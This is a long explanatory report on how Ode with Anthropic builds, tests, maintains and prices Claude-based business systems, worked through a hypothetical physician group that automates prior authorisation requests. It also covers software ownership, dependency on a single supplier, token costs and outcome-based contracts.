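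The instructions have to spell out what experienced staff take for granted. In the receipts example, the AI flagged a snow brush from a car-parts shop as unrelated to travel. The experts considered it a valid travel expense because a driver might need it to clear the windscreen. The engineers explained the principle in the instructions and added a similar example about engine oil. The clerks in the physician group would have to explain what counts as proof of earlier treatment, and for which insurers.

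OpenAI's guide recommends trying a more capable model and clearer instructions first, then adding examples, tools and helper models. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, comes last. The guide warns that if engineers fine-tune a model around poor instructions, the poor performance can persist even after they improve the instructions.

**Connectors.** Claude has to read the patient's record and the insurer's criteria. Anthropic already offers some of the connections the group needs. Claude for Healthcare can connect directly to the coverage database of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the standard list of diagnosis codes and the registry of healthcare providers, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. Private insurers' criteria may be harder to get, since they could be spread over web portals and long documents.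 The group's IT staff have to grant access to the records system and explain how it works.

This part often takes longer than expected. Chang reports that the engineers at Airbyte underestimated the ordinary software work. They had expected to download technical documentation and give it to a model, but the documents varied widely in structure, and many were behind logins or interactive pages.

Ordinary code is better than a model at tasks that must give the same result every time. Airbyte used the model to answer narrow questions, such as which login method a service used, and code to assemble the final file from the answers. The physician group could do the same. Claude would find the passage in the record that meets each criterion, and code would fill in the form, copy the patient's insurance number and stop any request with an empty field.

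Fractional AI also split large questions into small ones, because models at the time stopped following instructions when a question had many layers. This is less necessary with current models, but small questions still make it easier to see which part of a draft went wrong.

The clerk reviewing the answers should see each one beside the passage in the record that supports it, because rereading the whole record would use up the five minutes. A chat window would present this poorly. Ode's engineers have argued that using chat by default limits what AI can do, according to Ode with Anthropic's job advertisement *Bring Your Own Engineering Team*. In the physician group, drafts could appear in the list of requests that clerks already work through.

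Anthropic's people differ slightly on how much of the old process to keep. In the May announcement, Anthropic described tools that fit into existing workflows. De Jong told Snowflake that customers should rethink a whole process rather than rebuild it piece by piece. In a redesigned process, Claude might begin the request as soon as the doctor orders the scan, while the patient is still in the room and can answer questions about earlier treatment. That could save more than faster drafting, but it changes the doctor's job as well as the clerk's, so more people have to agree to it. It seems safer to start with the clerks' existing list and move the request earlier in a second phase.

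In August 2026, Ode with Anthropic announced that it was building AI systems for authorisation work into the platform of PointClickCare, a health technology company for senior care. The companies promised that clinicians would keep oversight but did not describe the design.

### Testing

Engineers test the system by running it on the evaluation set and scoring the results. OpenAI's guide uses 18 scores of three kinds. Some check for an exact match, for instance on a receipt's total. Others measure how similar two pieces of text are. For the rest, a second model judges something less definite, such as whether the system left out any items.

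A model used as a grader can be wrong, so engineers should test it too. Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, recommends having people mark 100 outputs as pass or fail and comparing the model's verdicts with theirs. The comparison gives the grader's precision, which is the share of outputs it failed that were actually faulty, and its recall, which is the share of faulty outputs it caught. For the physician group, low recall would be more dangerous than low precision, because bad drafts would pass.

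Some low scores don't need attention. The receipts system got merchants' names wrong 85% of the time, mostly through differences such as "Shell Gasoline" for "Shell Oil #2144", but none of these errors affected whether a receipt went to audit. Missing a handwritten "X" mattered far more. The guide estimated that if 1% of receipts had such a mark, missing half of them would cost $75,000 a year.

A single overall score hides this kind of difference, and Ode with Anthropic says most evaluation setups fail because they combine everything into one score. tianpan.co's *The Single Quality Number That Doesn't Exist* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 test cases. A change to the instructions raises the overall pass rate from 87% to 88%, but the pass rate among 40 complicated refund cases falls from 75% to 40%. There are so many easy cases that a small gain on them outweighs this drop. In the physician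 group, the 40 cases might be requests for cancer drugs, where a delay does the most harm. The engineers should report results separately for each insurer and type of treatment, and the group's clinicians should decide which types must not get worse.

Scores show that something is wrong but not why, so the engineers also have to read the failed cases one by one and sort them by cause, which practitioners call error analysis. hamel.dev's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* calls skipping this step the most common mistake in AI development. In Husain and Shankar's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain puts error analysis and evaluation at 60–80% of development time on their projects. If Ode's projects are similar, its engineers spend more time finding out what is wrong with a system than writing the first version.

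Fixing one fault can also expose another. After the engineers in the receipts example improved the instructions, the system still got two of 20 decisions wrong, but they were different decisions. The part that judged receipts now added up the items correctly, so it detected a missing $0.35 fee that an earlier step had failed to read. The engineers could see this because they tested reading and judging separately. Engineers at the physician group would want to know whether Claude had missed a passage in the record or found it but misunderstood the insurer's rule.

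Small evaluation sets can mislead. When the engineers switched the receipts system to a cheaper model, it missed none of the eight receipts that needed an audit, and the estimated saving was roughly $119,000 a year. The guide warns against trusting that estimate, because the true miss rate must be above zero. By the guide's formula, a miss rate of about 8.5% would wipe out the saving, so a single miss among the eight, a rate of 12.5%, would have been enough to erase it.

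The physician group would need more cases than that. If 70 of 100 test drafts are usable, the true share could plausibly be from about 60% to 78%, which would save between 7,000 and 10,600 hours. That is enough to justify going on, but if only five of the 100 cases involve cancer drugs, the test can't show that those requests are safe.

### Running it with a few users

Neither Ode nor Fractional AI has described in detail how it moves a system from testing to its first users. Engineers commonly begin by running the new system beside the old process. For example, clerks at one clinic might prepare requests as usual for two weeks while Claude drafts the same requests, but nobody sends Claude's drafts to an insurer. The engineers compare the two sets, and then a few clerks start reviewing and sending Claude's drafts, perhaps for only one or two insurers.

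A trial can measure things that an evaluation set cannot, such as how long people take to review a draft. The assumption was five minutes, but it may take eight. At eight minutes, with 70% of drafts usable, the saving falls from 9,000 hours to 6,000. The trial also brings in cases that nobody thought to collect. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) explain how Zapier, which makes software for automating office tasks, turns failures on such cases into repeatable tests. They also warn that narrow tests can mislead a team choosing a model, and they leave the final decision to real users.

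The group has to supply clerks who will report problems and a manager who gives them time to do it. Clerks who volunteer tend to be the ones who like the new tool most, so their results may not carry over to a colleague who distrusts it and rechecks everything, or to one who trusts it too much.

Excessive trust is harder to detect. After a hundred good drafts, a clerk may approve the next one without reading it. Average review time would fall, and the project would look more successful. The engineers could add a few fictional drafts with known errors to the list and remove them before anything goes to an insurer. The share that clerks catch would give the group a measured figure to replace the invented 2% of missed errors.

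### Releasing it widely

Ode's product managers work with the customer's teams on rollout, training and "change management", which means helping staff adopt new ways of working. The advertisement says the aim is for the systems to "actually get used". If clerks keep preparing requests by hand because nobody has shown them the new list, the group pays for even a good system and saves nothing.

The clinics may also differ more than the trial suggested. One may use a different version of the records software, or its doctors may write much shorter notes that give Claude less evidence. The engineers would have to add such cases to the evaluation set and test again before each batch of clinics joins. The group's managers also have to decide what the clerks will do with the time they save, and preferably tell them before the release, because clerks who expect to lose their jobs have little reason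 to help correct drafts.

Taylor considers it too ambitious to expect results within weeks. Taylor told Just Curious that most of Fractional AI's development projects aimed to have a system in real use within three to six months, and that longer ones started with a phase that put some useful functions into use within six months. For the physician group, that phase might cover requests for scans for patients of its five largest insurers, while clerks continue to prepare requests for cancer drugs by hand.

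## What happens after launch, and who owns the result?

Once clerks in every clinic are using the physician group's new system, somebody has to maintain it. A system built on Claude needs more maintenance than ordinary business software because Anthropic regularly releases new models and switches off old ones.

### Why the system needs upkeep

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic gave notice that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop working on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. A customer whose system runs on Opus 4.5 has to choose a replacement, test it and switch over in that time, which includes Thanksgiving and Christmas.

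Customers can plan further ahead than that because Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Amazon Bedrock and the Google Cloud service that Google manages set their own retirement dates.

The customer's choice of replacement also matters. Make, which sells software for linking applications, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations still using Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after June 15, and suggested Sonnet 4.6 instead. Anthropic may retire Sonnet 4.6 as early as February 2027, so a customer that followed the suggestion could have to switch again after eight months. Anthropic now recommends the newer Sonnet 5.5.

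Moving a system to a newer Claude model may take more than changing the model's name in the code. Anthropic is phasing out three request settings, including "temperature", which controls how much Claude's answers vary from one request to the next. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets temperature to anything other than its default. A system that used a low temperature to keep its answers consistent could run on Opus 4.5 and fail on Opus 5.5. An engineer would have to remove the setting and try to get the same consistency through written instructions.

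Staff notice at once when a model is retired, because the system stops working. Changes in the customer's own business can be harder to spot. Suppose an insurer increases the physiotherapy it requires before a knee scan from four weeks to six. Claude would keep drafting requests under the old rule, and the drafts would look as good as before. The first sign might be a rise in refusals some weeks later.

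The evaluation set would not catch this, because its known good answers also follow the old rule. Someone who keeps up with the insurers' criteria has to correct those answers as well as Claude's instructions.

Connected software changes too. If the records database's supplier renames the field that holds physiotherapy dates, the connector may return nothing. Code that blocks incomplete forms would catch an empty box, but Claude might also draft a weaker request from the evidence it could still find.

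In the joint release GIC published, the partners promised systems designed from the first day to evolve with the models, but they didn't explain how. A sensible design would keep the model's name in one place and make the evaluation set easy to rerun. It would also keep workarounds for a model's weaknesses separate from the rest of the code, so engineers could delete them when a better model arrived. Someone would still have to make these changes, but the design would make them easier.

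### Retesting after a model change

Suppose the physician group has an evaluation set of 500 past requests, 400 routine and 100 urgent, and its engineers run both the old model and the proposed replacement on all of them. The numbers are invented:

| Cases | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (400) | 368 (92%) | 384 (96%) |
| Urgent (100) | 92 (92%) | 86 (86%) |
| All (500) | 460 (92%) | 470 (94%) |

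The new model makes fewer mistakes in total, with 16 fewer on routine requests but six more on urgent ones. That is an improvement only if an urgent mistake does less than about 2.7 times (16/6) as much harm as a routine one. Delaying a scan for a suspected tumour surely does more than 2.7 times as much harm as delaying one for a sore knee.

The evaluation set probably contains a larger share of urgent cases than the group's real work, because engineers collect difficult cases on purpose, and that difference changes the calculation. If only 5% of real requests are urgent, then in every 1,000 requests the new model gets 38 more routine ones right and three more urgent ones wrong, so the break-even ratio is about 13. The group's doctors should decide how much worse an urgent mistake is than a routine one, preferably before they see the results.

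Chance could also explain a difference of six cases in 100. Both models answered the same requests, so the engineers can compare them case by case. If the new model failed six urgent cases that the old one got right, and corrected none of the old one's errors, the probability of a split at least that uneven between two equally good models would be only about 3%. If it failed ten and corrected four, the net loss would still be six, but that probability would be about 18%.

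The engineers would then read the failed cases. A clearer instruction may solve the problem. If it doesn't, the engineers could move routine requests to the new model and keep urgent ones on the old one. Using several models in one system is not unusual. In an interview published by Anthropic, a customer named Park describes choosing a model for each task in a support service, because summaries need to be fast and checks for invented statements need to be accurate. Park's team also keeps a test set built from real examples.

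But keeping the old model is only a temporary solution. If it were Opus 4.5, the group would have until 22 January to find another model for its urgent requests or give those requests back to the clerks.

### Who does the work after the handover

Anthropic promised long-term support in May, and the joint release issued the same day also mentioned maintaining systems. In Hellman & Friedman's July launch release, the partners described Ode's work as finding uses for AI and building the systems, but did not mention maintenance.

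Ode with Anthropic tells job applicants that what it ships keeps working "long after we've handed it over". The claim is about software quality, but the wording implies that Ode hands the system over at some point. The expected pace of two to three products per engineer a year also suggests that engineers move on to other products.

Long-term support is still possible at that pace, but it would take a growing share of the engineers' time. A pod of four engineers that finished three products a year and stayed responsible for all of them would have nine systems to look after by the end of its third year. If each needed four weeks of one engineer's time a year, upkeep would take 36 of the pod's roughly 180 working weeks, or a fifth. Ode would have to accept fewer new projects, set up a separate support team or leave more of the upkeep to customers.

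Support could take several forms. One is a retainer, where the customer pays a regular fee for a set number of engineers' hours. That would suit model changes, which are occasional and fairly predictable. Monitoring is more continuous. Someone watches the refusal rate and checks a sample of drafts every week, which is how the group would discover the insurer's new physiotherapy rule. Ode could also train the customer's staff to do some of the work. A clerk could learn to update the test answers and an IT employee to rerun the tests, though neither could easily rewrite a connector.

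Ode has not published terms for any of these. Recall's *Inside Ode with Anthropic* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch podcast with Taylor and Siegel, mentions measuring a system's performance consistently over time, but this may refer only to the months of development.

The Information's November report on Ode's contracts, *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, provides slightly better evidence. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) summarizes the report's main findings in French. AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so some details may be wrong. According to the summary, most customers pay a fixed fee for development and launch. Upkeep is therefore probably either a separate purchase or the customer's own job, and customers would benefit from settling which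 before signing.

### Who owns the software

Most of Ode's customers reportedly keep the software Ode builds for them. They can keep using it, and even resell it, without paying Ode a royalty. One customer, the compliance-software company LogicGate, holds full rights to its system and sells it to other businesses.

According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic's own engineering team instead tries to keep ownership of the software it builds and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused these terms. A customer's rights to software that embedded engineers build on Claude may therefore be quite different depending on whether Ode or Anthropic employs the engineers.

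Ode's customers may not own every line of code. According to Recall, Ode's founders talk about reusable building blocks that make projects faster, and Ode can't give more than one customer exclusive ownership of the same block. Software firms commonly keep ownership of the shared parts and give each customer a permanent licence to use them. A customer should ask which parts are shared and check that it owns the instructions to Claude and the evaluation set, which are easy to forget in a software contract.

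Anthropic always retains ownership of the model. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for API access, a customer may use Claude to power products it sells, but may not resell access to Claude itself without approval. The physician group could therefore sell its Claude-based authorisation system to other clinics. Each sale would also benefit Anthropic by increasing paid use of the model.

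Under the same contract, Claude's output belongs to the "Customer", meaning whoever holds the account. If Ode opened the account, the physician group's rights to its own drafts would depend on its contract with Ode, and Anthropic's retirement emails would go to Ode. The group could avoid both problems by opening the account in its own name. Ode has not said who normally holds the account.

### What returns to Anthropic

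Under its commercial terms, Anthropic may not train models on what a customer sends to Claude or on what Claude sends back. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who join its Development Partner Program. Anthropic may also keep and review data from certain "Covered Models" for safety purposes, even if it had agreed not to retain that customer's data. A physician group that handles patient records should therefore check whether a new model is a Covered Model before switching to it.

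Feedback falls under a different rule. If a pod reports that a new model leaves out secondary diagnoses, Anthropic may use the report to improve Claude without owing the customer anything. Most customers would probably welcome the fix.

Product ideas are more contentious. A clerk's explanation of how an insurer applies its criteria in practice may never pass through Claude, in which case the ban on training would not cover it. Anthropic's terms include a confidentiality clause, but this might not stop an engineer from drawing a general lesson, such as that many medical groups need a tool to track changes in insurers' rules. Anthropic could build that tool without seeing any patient records. Palantir developed much of its product from this kind of fieldwork.

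In July 2026, the news outlet Semafor argued that engineers sent out by AI laboratories return with a deep understanding of how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate, which can look like "reconnaissance". Anthropic already sells products for law firms and design firms. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, replied that its coding agent, Claude Code, had not put the coding companies Replit and Cursor out of business, and that Anthropic was not trying to replace whole markets.

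Two surviving companies in one market are weak evidence about the others. The risk varies a lot between customers. Anthropic is unlikely to open clinics, and the physician group might even save money if Anthropic turned the group's custom connector into a standard product and maintained it. A software company has more to lose, because the feature it hires Ode to build may be what sets it apart from competitors.

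Ode also learns from its customers. Recall mentions learning across projects and a possible future AI agent that learns the forward deployed engineer's job from how employees do it. Each customer benefits from the lessons of earlier projects and contributes lessons to later ones, which may be for a competitor. The partners have not published rules on how much of what it learns Ode may share with Anthropic.

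### Does embedding make customers dependent?

Emma Rowand, an analyst at the investment firm Activant Capital, thinks AI laboratories are competing to become part of companies' operations before AI models become interchangeable. "These labs are building land-grab vehicles, and the land is operational dependency," Rowand said in the Barron's article carried by Mint. If models were interchangeable, customers could buy the cheapest, unless switching suppliers had become too difficult.

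The obvious reply is that Ode's customers own their code and can take it elsewhere, and that Ode itself sometimes builds on rival models. Siegel compares choosing a model to choosing a programming language, according to The Next Web, in that it matters but doesn't decide the project. The comparison also works against Siegel, because translating a finished system into another programming language can be very expensive. How hard it is to change the model depends on the part of the system:

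| Part of the system | Can the customer move it to another company's model? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation set | Yes, unchanged |
| Ordinary code and the review screen | Yes, with small changes |
| Connectors written for the customer | Mostly |
| Anthropic's ready-made connectors | Probably not; the customer would need substitutes |
| Instructions to Claude | Partly; engineers would have to revise and retest them |
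| A fine-tuned version of Claude | No, but the customer keeps its training examples |
| Knowledge of how Claude tends to fail | No |

If Siegel is right that most of the effort goes into the system around the model, the customer could keep most of what it paid for if it switched to another model. The evaluation set is especially useful because it shows how hard a switch would be. The physician group could run its 500 cases through a rival model once a year. If the rival came within a point or two of Claude's score after a few days' work on the instructions, and did no worse on urgent cases, the group could switch fairly easily.

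The group owns Claude's drafts, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing AI models. The group should therefore ask a lawyer before using thousands of those drafts to train a replacement for Claude.

Owning the code helps a company less if nobody on its staff can change it, and Anthropic chose mid-sized companies as customers because they lack engineers who can. When Anthropic retires a model, the physician group may have full rights to its software and still need to find an engineer within 60 days. Ode would be the natural choice because its engineers know the system. Another firm could take over, but it would first need time to study the code, especially if Ode had left poor documentation.

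The group may also lose the ability to work without the system. With 9,000 hours saved a year, it might leave four or five clerks' posts unfilled, and the remaining clerks could not then prepare every request by hand. Anthropic can end its standard contract on 30 days' notice and generally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic has little reason to drop a paying customer, but the group still needs a plan for an interruption.

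Rowand's criticism applies most strongly when Anthropic's own engineers build the software and Anthropic keeps it, because a customer that leaves Anthropic could lose the whole system. An Ode customer that holds the code, the evaluation set and the account can replace Claude with some effort. Managing without skilled engineers would be harder, whichever company's model the customer used.

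## How does this differ from buying API access?

A company that hires Ode normally also pays for API access, because the finished system sends text to Claude. Ode's fee covers the work around the model, which a company that buys only API access has to do or arrange itself.

| | API access alone | A project with Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the use? | The customer | Ode and the customer together |
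| Who writes the software? | The customer's programmers, or a firm it hires | Ode's engineers, with some help from Anthropic's |
| Who tests it? | The customer | Ode's engineers, using answers that the customer's experts have checked |
| Who maintains it? | The customer | Probably the customer, unless it also pays Ode for support |
| Who bears the loss if it fails? | The customer | Mostly the customer; in a few contracts Ode would also lose a bonus |
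| What does the customer pay for? | Tokens | Usually a fixed project fee, plus tokens |
| What skills does the customer need? | Programming, testing, data security and knowledge of the work | Knowledge of the work, IT staff who can grant access, and a manager who can settle disputes |

The two purchases differ less in their risk of loss than a buyer might expect. A company that builds a poor system on its own wastes some tokens and a lot of its programmers' time. A company that hires Ode for a fixed fee owes that fee even if its staff ignore the system, although it could make a claim if the software didn't meet the contract. Ode has not published its warranty terms.

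### What 60,000 requests cost

The physician group in the earlier example sends 60,000 prior authorisation requests a year. Suppose Claude reads 20,000 tokens for each request (about 15,000 words of patient records, insurer's criteria and instructions) and writes 2,000. That comes to 1.2 billion input tokens and 120 million output tokens a year.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 at half those rates. Fable 5.2, a more capable model for difficult technical work, costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The small Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts under 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

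| Model | Input | Output | Total for the year | Per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $120 | $60 | $180 | 0.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3,600 | 6 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $7,200 | 12 cents |
| Fable 5.2 | $9,600 | $4,800 | $14,400 | 24 cents |

Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so $7,200 is a reasonable first estimate. The group could pay half price for requests that can wait for an answer, such as drafts that clerks review the next morning. Anthropic also charges much less for text that Claude has processed in the last few minutes. If half of the input were the same instructions and criteria each time, reusing them could cut the bill to about $4,900, plus a small charge for storing the text. Keeping all processing in the United States adds 10%.

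The number of tokens is much less certain than the price. A system that searches the patient's record, drafts the request and then checks its own draft might call Claude ten times per request. If each call used as many tokens as the single call above, the bill would be $72,000. Newer models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and the customer can set how much they write. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at different reasoning settings. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, or 36 times as much.

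Willison found that Haiku 5.5 splits the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did, so its real price is higher than the list price suggests. It is still far cheaper than Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. On the older Opus 4.1, the physician group's requests would have cost $27,000 a year.

### Engineering usually costs more than tokens

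Ode charged LogicGate, the compliance-software company, a fixed fee of a few million dollars for its project, according to Le Fil IA's summary of The Information's report. Ode and LogicGate announced the project in July without naming a price. If the fee was $3 million, it would pay for more than 400 years of the physician group's Opus 5.5 use.

LogicGate bought a different system, and a project for the physician group could cost much less. The comparison also leaves out what the group would spend on engineers if it bought API access alone. Three people working on the project for six months, at a full cost of $250,000 a year each, would cost $375,000, which would still pay for 52 years of tokens. If a clerk earning $30 an hour spent half an hour correcting each of 500 test answers, the evaluation set alone would cost $7,500, more than a year's model use. Running all 500 cases through Opus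 5.5 would cost about $60.

The price of tokens should therefore have little influence on whether a company like this hires Ode. The decision depends more on how much the project will save and whether the company could do the work itself.

The 9,000 hours a year the physician group hopes to save are worth $270,000 at $30 an hour, or about $263,000 after token costs. A $3 million project would take more than 11 years to pay for itself, and the group would have to replace several models in that time. To recover its money within three years, the group could pay at most about $790,000, excluding maintenance. Its own three-person team would pay for itself in about 17 months, if the group could hire three capable people.

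### When API access alone is the better purchase

API access alone suits a company that knows what it wants to build and employs people who can build and maintain it. This is often true of software companies. They may also prefer to keep the work in-house because the new feature is part of what they sell, and their programmers will need to change it every few weeks.

API access also suits small or uncertain uses. If a task takes one clerk two hours a week, no project fee will pay for itself, but an employee with some programming experience might automate most of it in a few days. A company that isn't sure whether Claude can do a task can test it cheaply. For the physician group, a programmer could run 500 old requests through Opus 5.5 for about $60 and ask clerks how many of the drafts they would have sent. A good result would suggest that the group needs less help than it thought. Ode could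 still succeed after a poor one, since better instructions and connectors might help a lot.

Ode is more useful when the saving is large and nobody at the company has built such a system before. If the group's own engineers took 18 months instead of six because they were inexperienced, the group would spend another $750,000 on their pay and lose about $263,000 in delayed savings. Its total cost would then be about $1.4 million, and a project with Ode at half that price would have been the better choice.

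Model use can also cost more than engineering. If a retailer's system answered ten million customer questions a year at 12 cents each, the retailer would pay $1.2 million a year for tokens, and the total would pass a $3 million project fee after two and a half years. Agents that work on one task for hours can cost as much with far fewer requests. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the 12 months to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

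For customers that size, engineers can earn their fee by reducing the bill. A customer that spends $10 million a year might save a few million of that by moving its simpler requests to a cheaper model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs. Anthropic, which owns part of Ode, earns less when the bill falls.

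### How Ode charges

Most of Ode's customers pay a fixed fee. According to Le Fil IA, Ode was working with several dozen companies in November 2026, and fewer than 10% of them also paid bonuses that depended on results. Ode wants to raise that share.

Under a fixed fee, Ode bears the risk of delay, because it must finish the work for the agreed sum even if its engineers need two extra months. The customer still bears the risk that the system works as described but saves little. For a bank or hospital group that has never bought an AI system, that second risk is probably more worrying.

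Some of Ode's managers first suggested investing in customers alongside the existing owners, so that Ode would profit if a customer's business improved. Blackstone's teams rejected this and preferred bonuses. Yet all of Ode's customers from Blackstone's portfolio, at least six companies including Citrin Cooperman, pay fixed fees. This may be because Blackstone has an interest on both sides of these contracts, and a fixed price is easier to defend to each company's other investors than a bonus calculated afterwards.

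### Paying for results

Ode has not published a formula for its bonuses. A simple contract of this kind would use:

payment = fixed fee + share × measured saving

For the physician group, the measured saving could be:

saving = number of requests × (minutes before − minutes after) ÷ 60 × hourly wage

Each request takes 20 minutes by hand and an average of 11 with Claude, including the drafts that clerks have to redo. At $30 an hour, that saves $270,000 over 60,000 requests. With a 20% share, Ode would earn a $54,000 bonus each year on top of its fixed fee. If Ode had lowered the fixed fee by $100,000 to win the contract, it would need almost two years of bonuses to make that up, which may help explain why so few contracts include bonuses.

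The parties have to agree on every number in the formula. The baseline, the 20 minutes a request took before the project, is probably the hardest to agree on. If the engineers timed the clerks during two weeks of unusually easy requests and recorded 18 minutes, the measured saving would fall from nine minutes per request to seven. That 10% error in the baseline would cut the bonus by 22%, because the saving is the difference between two larger numbers. If they recorded 22 minutes instead, the customer would overpay by the same amount.

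The saving should also be counted per request. If insurers stopped requiring approval for some scans and the group sent only 50,000 requests, its clerks would spend about 10,800 fewer hours on them than before the project, but only 7,500 of those hours would be due to the new system.

Attribution means working out how much of an improvement the system caused. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) quotes a warning from the payments company Stripe that a successful sale "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". Stripe says that without explicit rules, customers may dispute whether the supplier deserves the credit. The physician group could resolve much of this by first introducing the system in a randomly chosen half of its clinics. If the average time fell from 20 minutes to 11 in those clinics, and from 20 to 18 in the others because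 one insurer had shortened its form, the system would have saved seven minutes rather than nine. But the group would have to delay the benefits in the other half of its clinics.

A bonus also gives the supplier a reason to favor whatever is easy to measure and quick to improve. For example, minutes per request fall if clerks approve drafts without reading them. If the formula counted only those minutes, Ode would receive the full $54,000, despite the 3,360 hours that missed errors added in the earlier estimate. Subtracting those hours would reduce the bonus to about $34,000. Neither formula would include the harm from delayed scans, so the contract would need a separate limit on refusals or delays.

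Ode takes on risks too. If the group's managers never tell clerks to use the new list, Ode earns no bonus, even if the system works. It would so want the contract to require the customer to use the system, but a customer may be reluctant to promise that before seeing it.

According to Le Fil IA, Ode usually negotiates performance terms after the customer has signed, at the end of an exploratory phase in which it collects data. This lets both sides set the baseline from real measurements. But the customer is already committed by then, and Ode's engineers may know better than the customer's managers which targets will be easy to reach. Before signing, a customer could protect itself by agreeing with Ode on who will do the measuring and by keeping the right to leave after the exploratory phase.

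The bonuses that Blackstone's teams favour generally depend on one division of a company meeting targets for EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Accountants calculate EBITDA anyway, so nobody has to time clerks, but prices, wages and a good sales season all affect it. It also may not change at all after a real improvement, such as the physician group's clerks using their free hours to answer patients' calls.

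Investment firms care about EBITDA partly because buyers often price a company as a multiple of it. If a buyer would pay ten times EBITDA for a company, a lasting saving of $263,000 a year adds about $2.6 million to its price. An owner that plans to sell in two years may therefore accept a fee that would take a decade to recover from savings alone, if the buyer believes the savings will continue.

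Other suppliers have gone further in tying fees to results. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer's support question. In the formula, the fixed fee is then zero. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, negotiates some contracts based on added revenue or reduced costs, according to PYMNTS. Hyde, a competitor of Ode backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results such as car sales, according to Le Fil IA. Hyde sends two engineers for about four weeks and also charges a recurring fee for its platform.

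These arrangements are still unusual. Mondaq's *Outcome-Based Software Pricing* analyses 65 software companies and finds only four that charge entirely by outcome. All four work in customer service or similar fields, where a supplier can count and check each result. At 53 of the 65 companies (82%), the customer bears the loss if the software doesn't deliver. Most of Ode's results are harder to count than closed support tickets. An auditor's work, for example, has no obvious unit that both sides could count. Ode may therefore find it difficult to move far beyond 10% unless it chooses simpler projects.

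### Why Anthropic wants this work done

Anthropic's revenue depends on customers continuing to use Claude. About 80% of the $16.28 billion it earned in the first half of 2026 came from business customers that pay by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In its S-1, quoted by Financial Express, Anthropic says it expects such payments to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue.

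Anthropic warns in its S-1 that many of these customers' contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic itself has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and owes much of that whether or not customers need it. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than the revenue it earned in the previous six months.

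Forrester advises customers to resist long contracts so that they don't become tied to one supplier, and Palazzolo reports in *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* that many large businesses are renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. A system that staff use every day can keep a customer paying without a long contract. This makes projects like Ode's useful to Anthropic, but it is also why people worry about dependency.

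For every $100 that a group of customers paid Anthropic in one year, a year later the same group was paying about $900, even after counting those that left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Ode's customers did the same, a first project could lead to much larger token sales. They may not, because a few very large accounts can skew such an average, and five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, as Muppidi and Hirsch report.

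The physician group's token bill is $7,200 a year, so Anthropic would need about 139 such systems to earn $1 million a year. Mid-sized companies will matter to its revenue only if they use Claude for many tasks, or for agents that consume far more tokens per task. Anthropic may also profit as a part-owner of Ode, which collects the larger fee.

Investors in Ode expect services to be a large market. Lichtenberg writes that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. The figure appears to come from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Julien Bek, a partner there, argued in April 2026 that the next great company would sell finished work done with AI, such as legal services or insurance processing. Sequoia is an investor in Ode, so it benefits if others believe this.

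Even if the ratio is right, most of the six dollars is not available to Ode. Ode builds systems for a customer's own staff to use, whereas the kind of company Bek describes would do the legal or insurance work itself and bill for it. The six dollars might also shrink to two or three if AI can process an insurance claim for a tenth of the present price, because competition may then push down what customers pay.

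### Does the work lower Anthropic's margins?

Critics quoted in Mint's article from Barron's say embedding engineers pulls AI developers into expensive, labour-intensive consulting and weakens the economics of a software business. Serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left about 85% of its revenue to pay for everything else, including research. Accenture's equivalent figure was 32% in 2023.

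By a rough calculation, the effect would be small at first. If Anthropic had earned another $1 billion from services in that half-year, at Accenture's margin, its overall margin would have fallen from about 85% to 82%. With $4 billion of services, it would have fallen to about 75%. Investors in a newly listed company might dislike even the smaller drop, but Anthropic would still have made more money in total.

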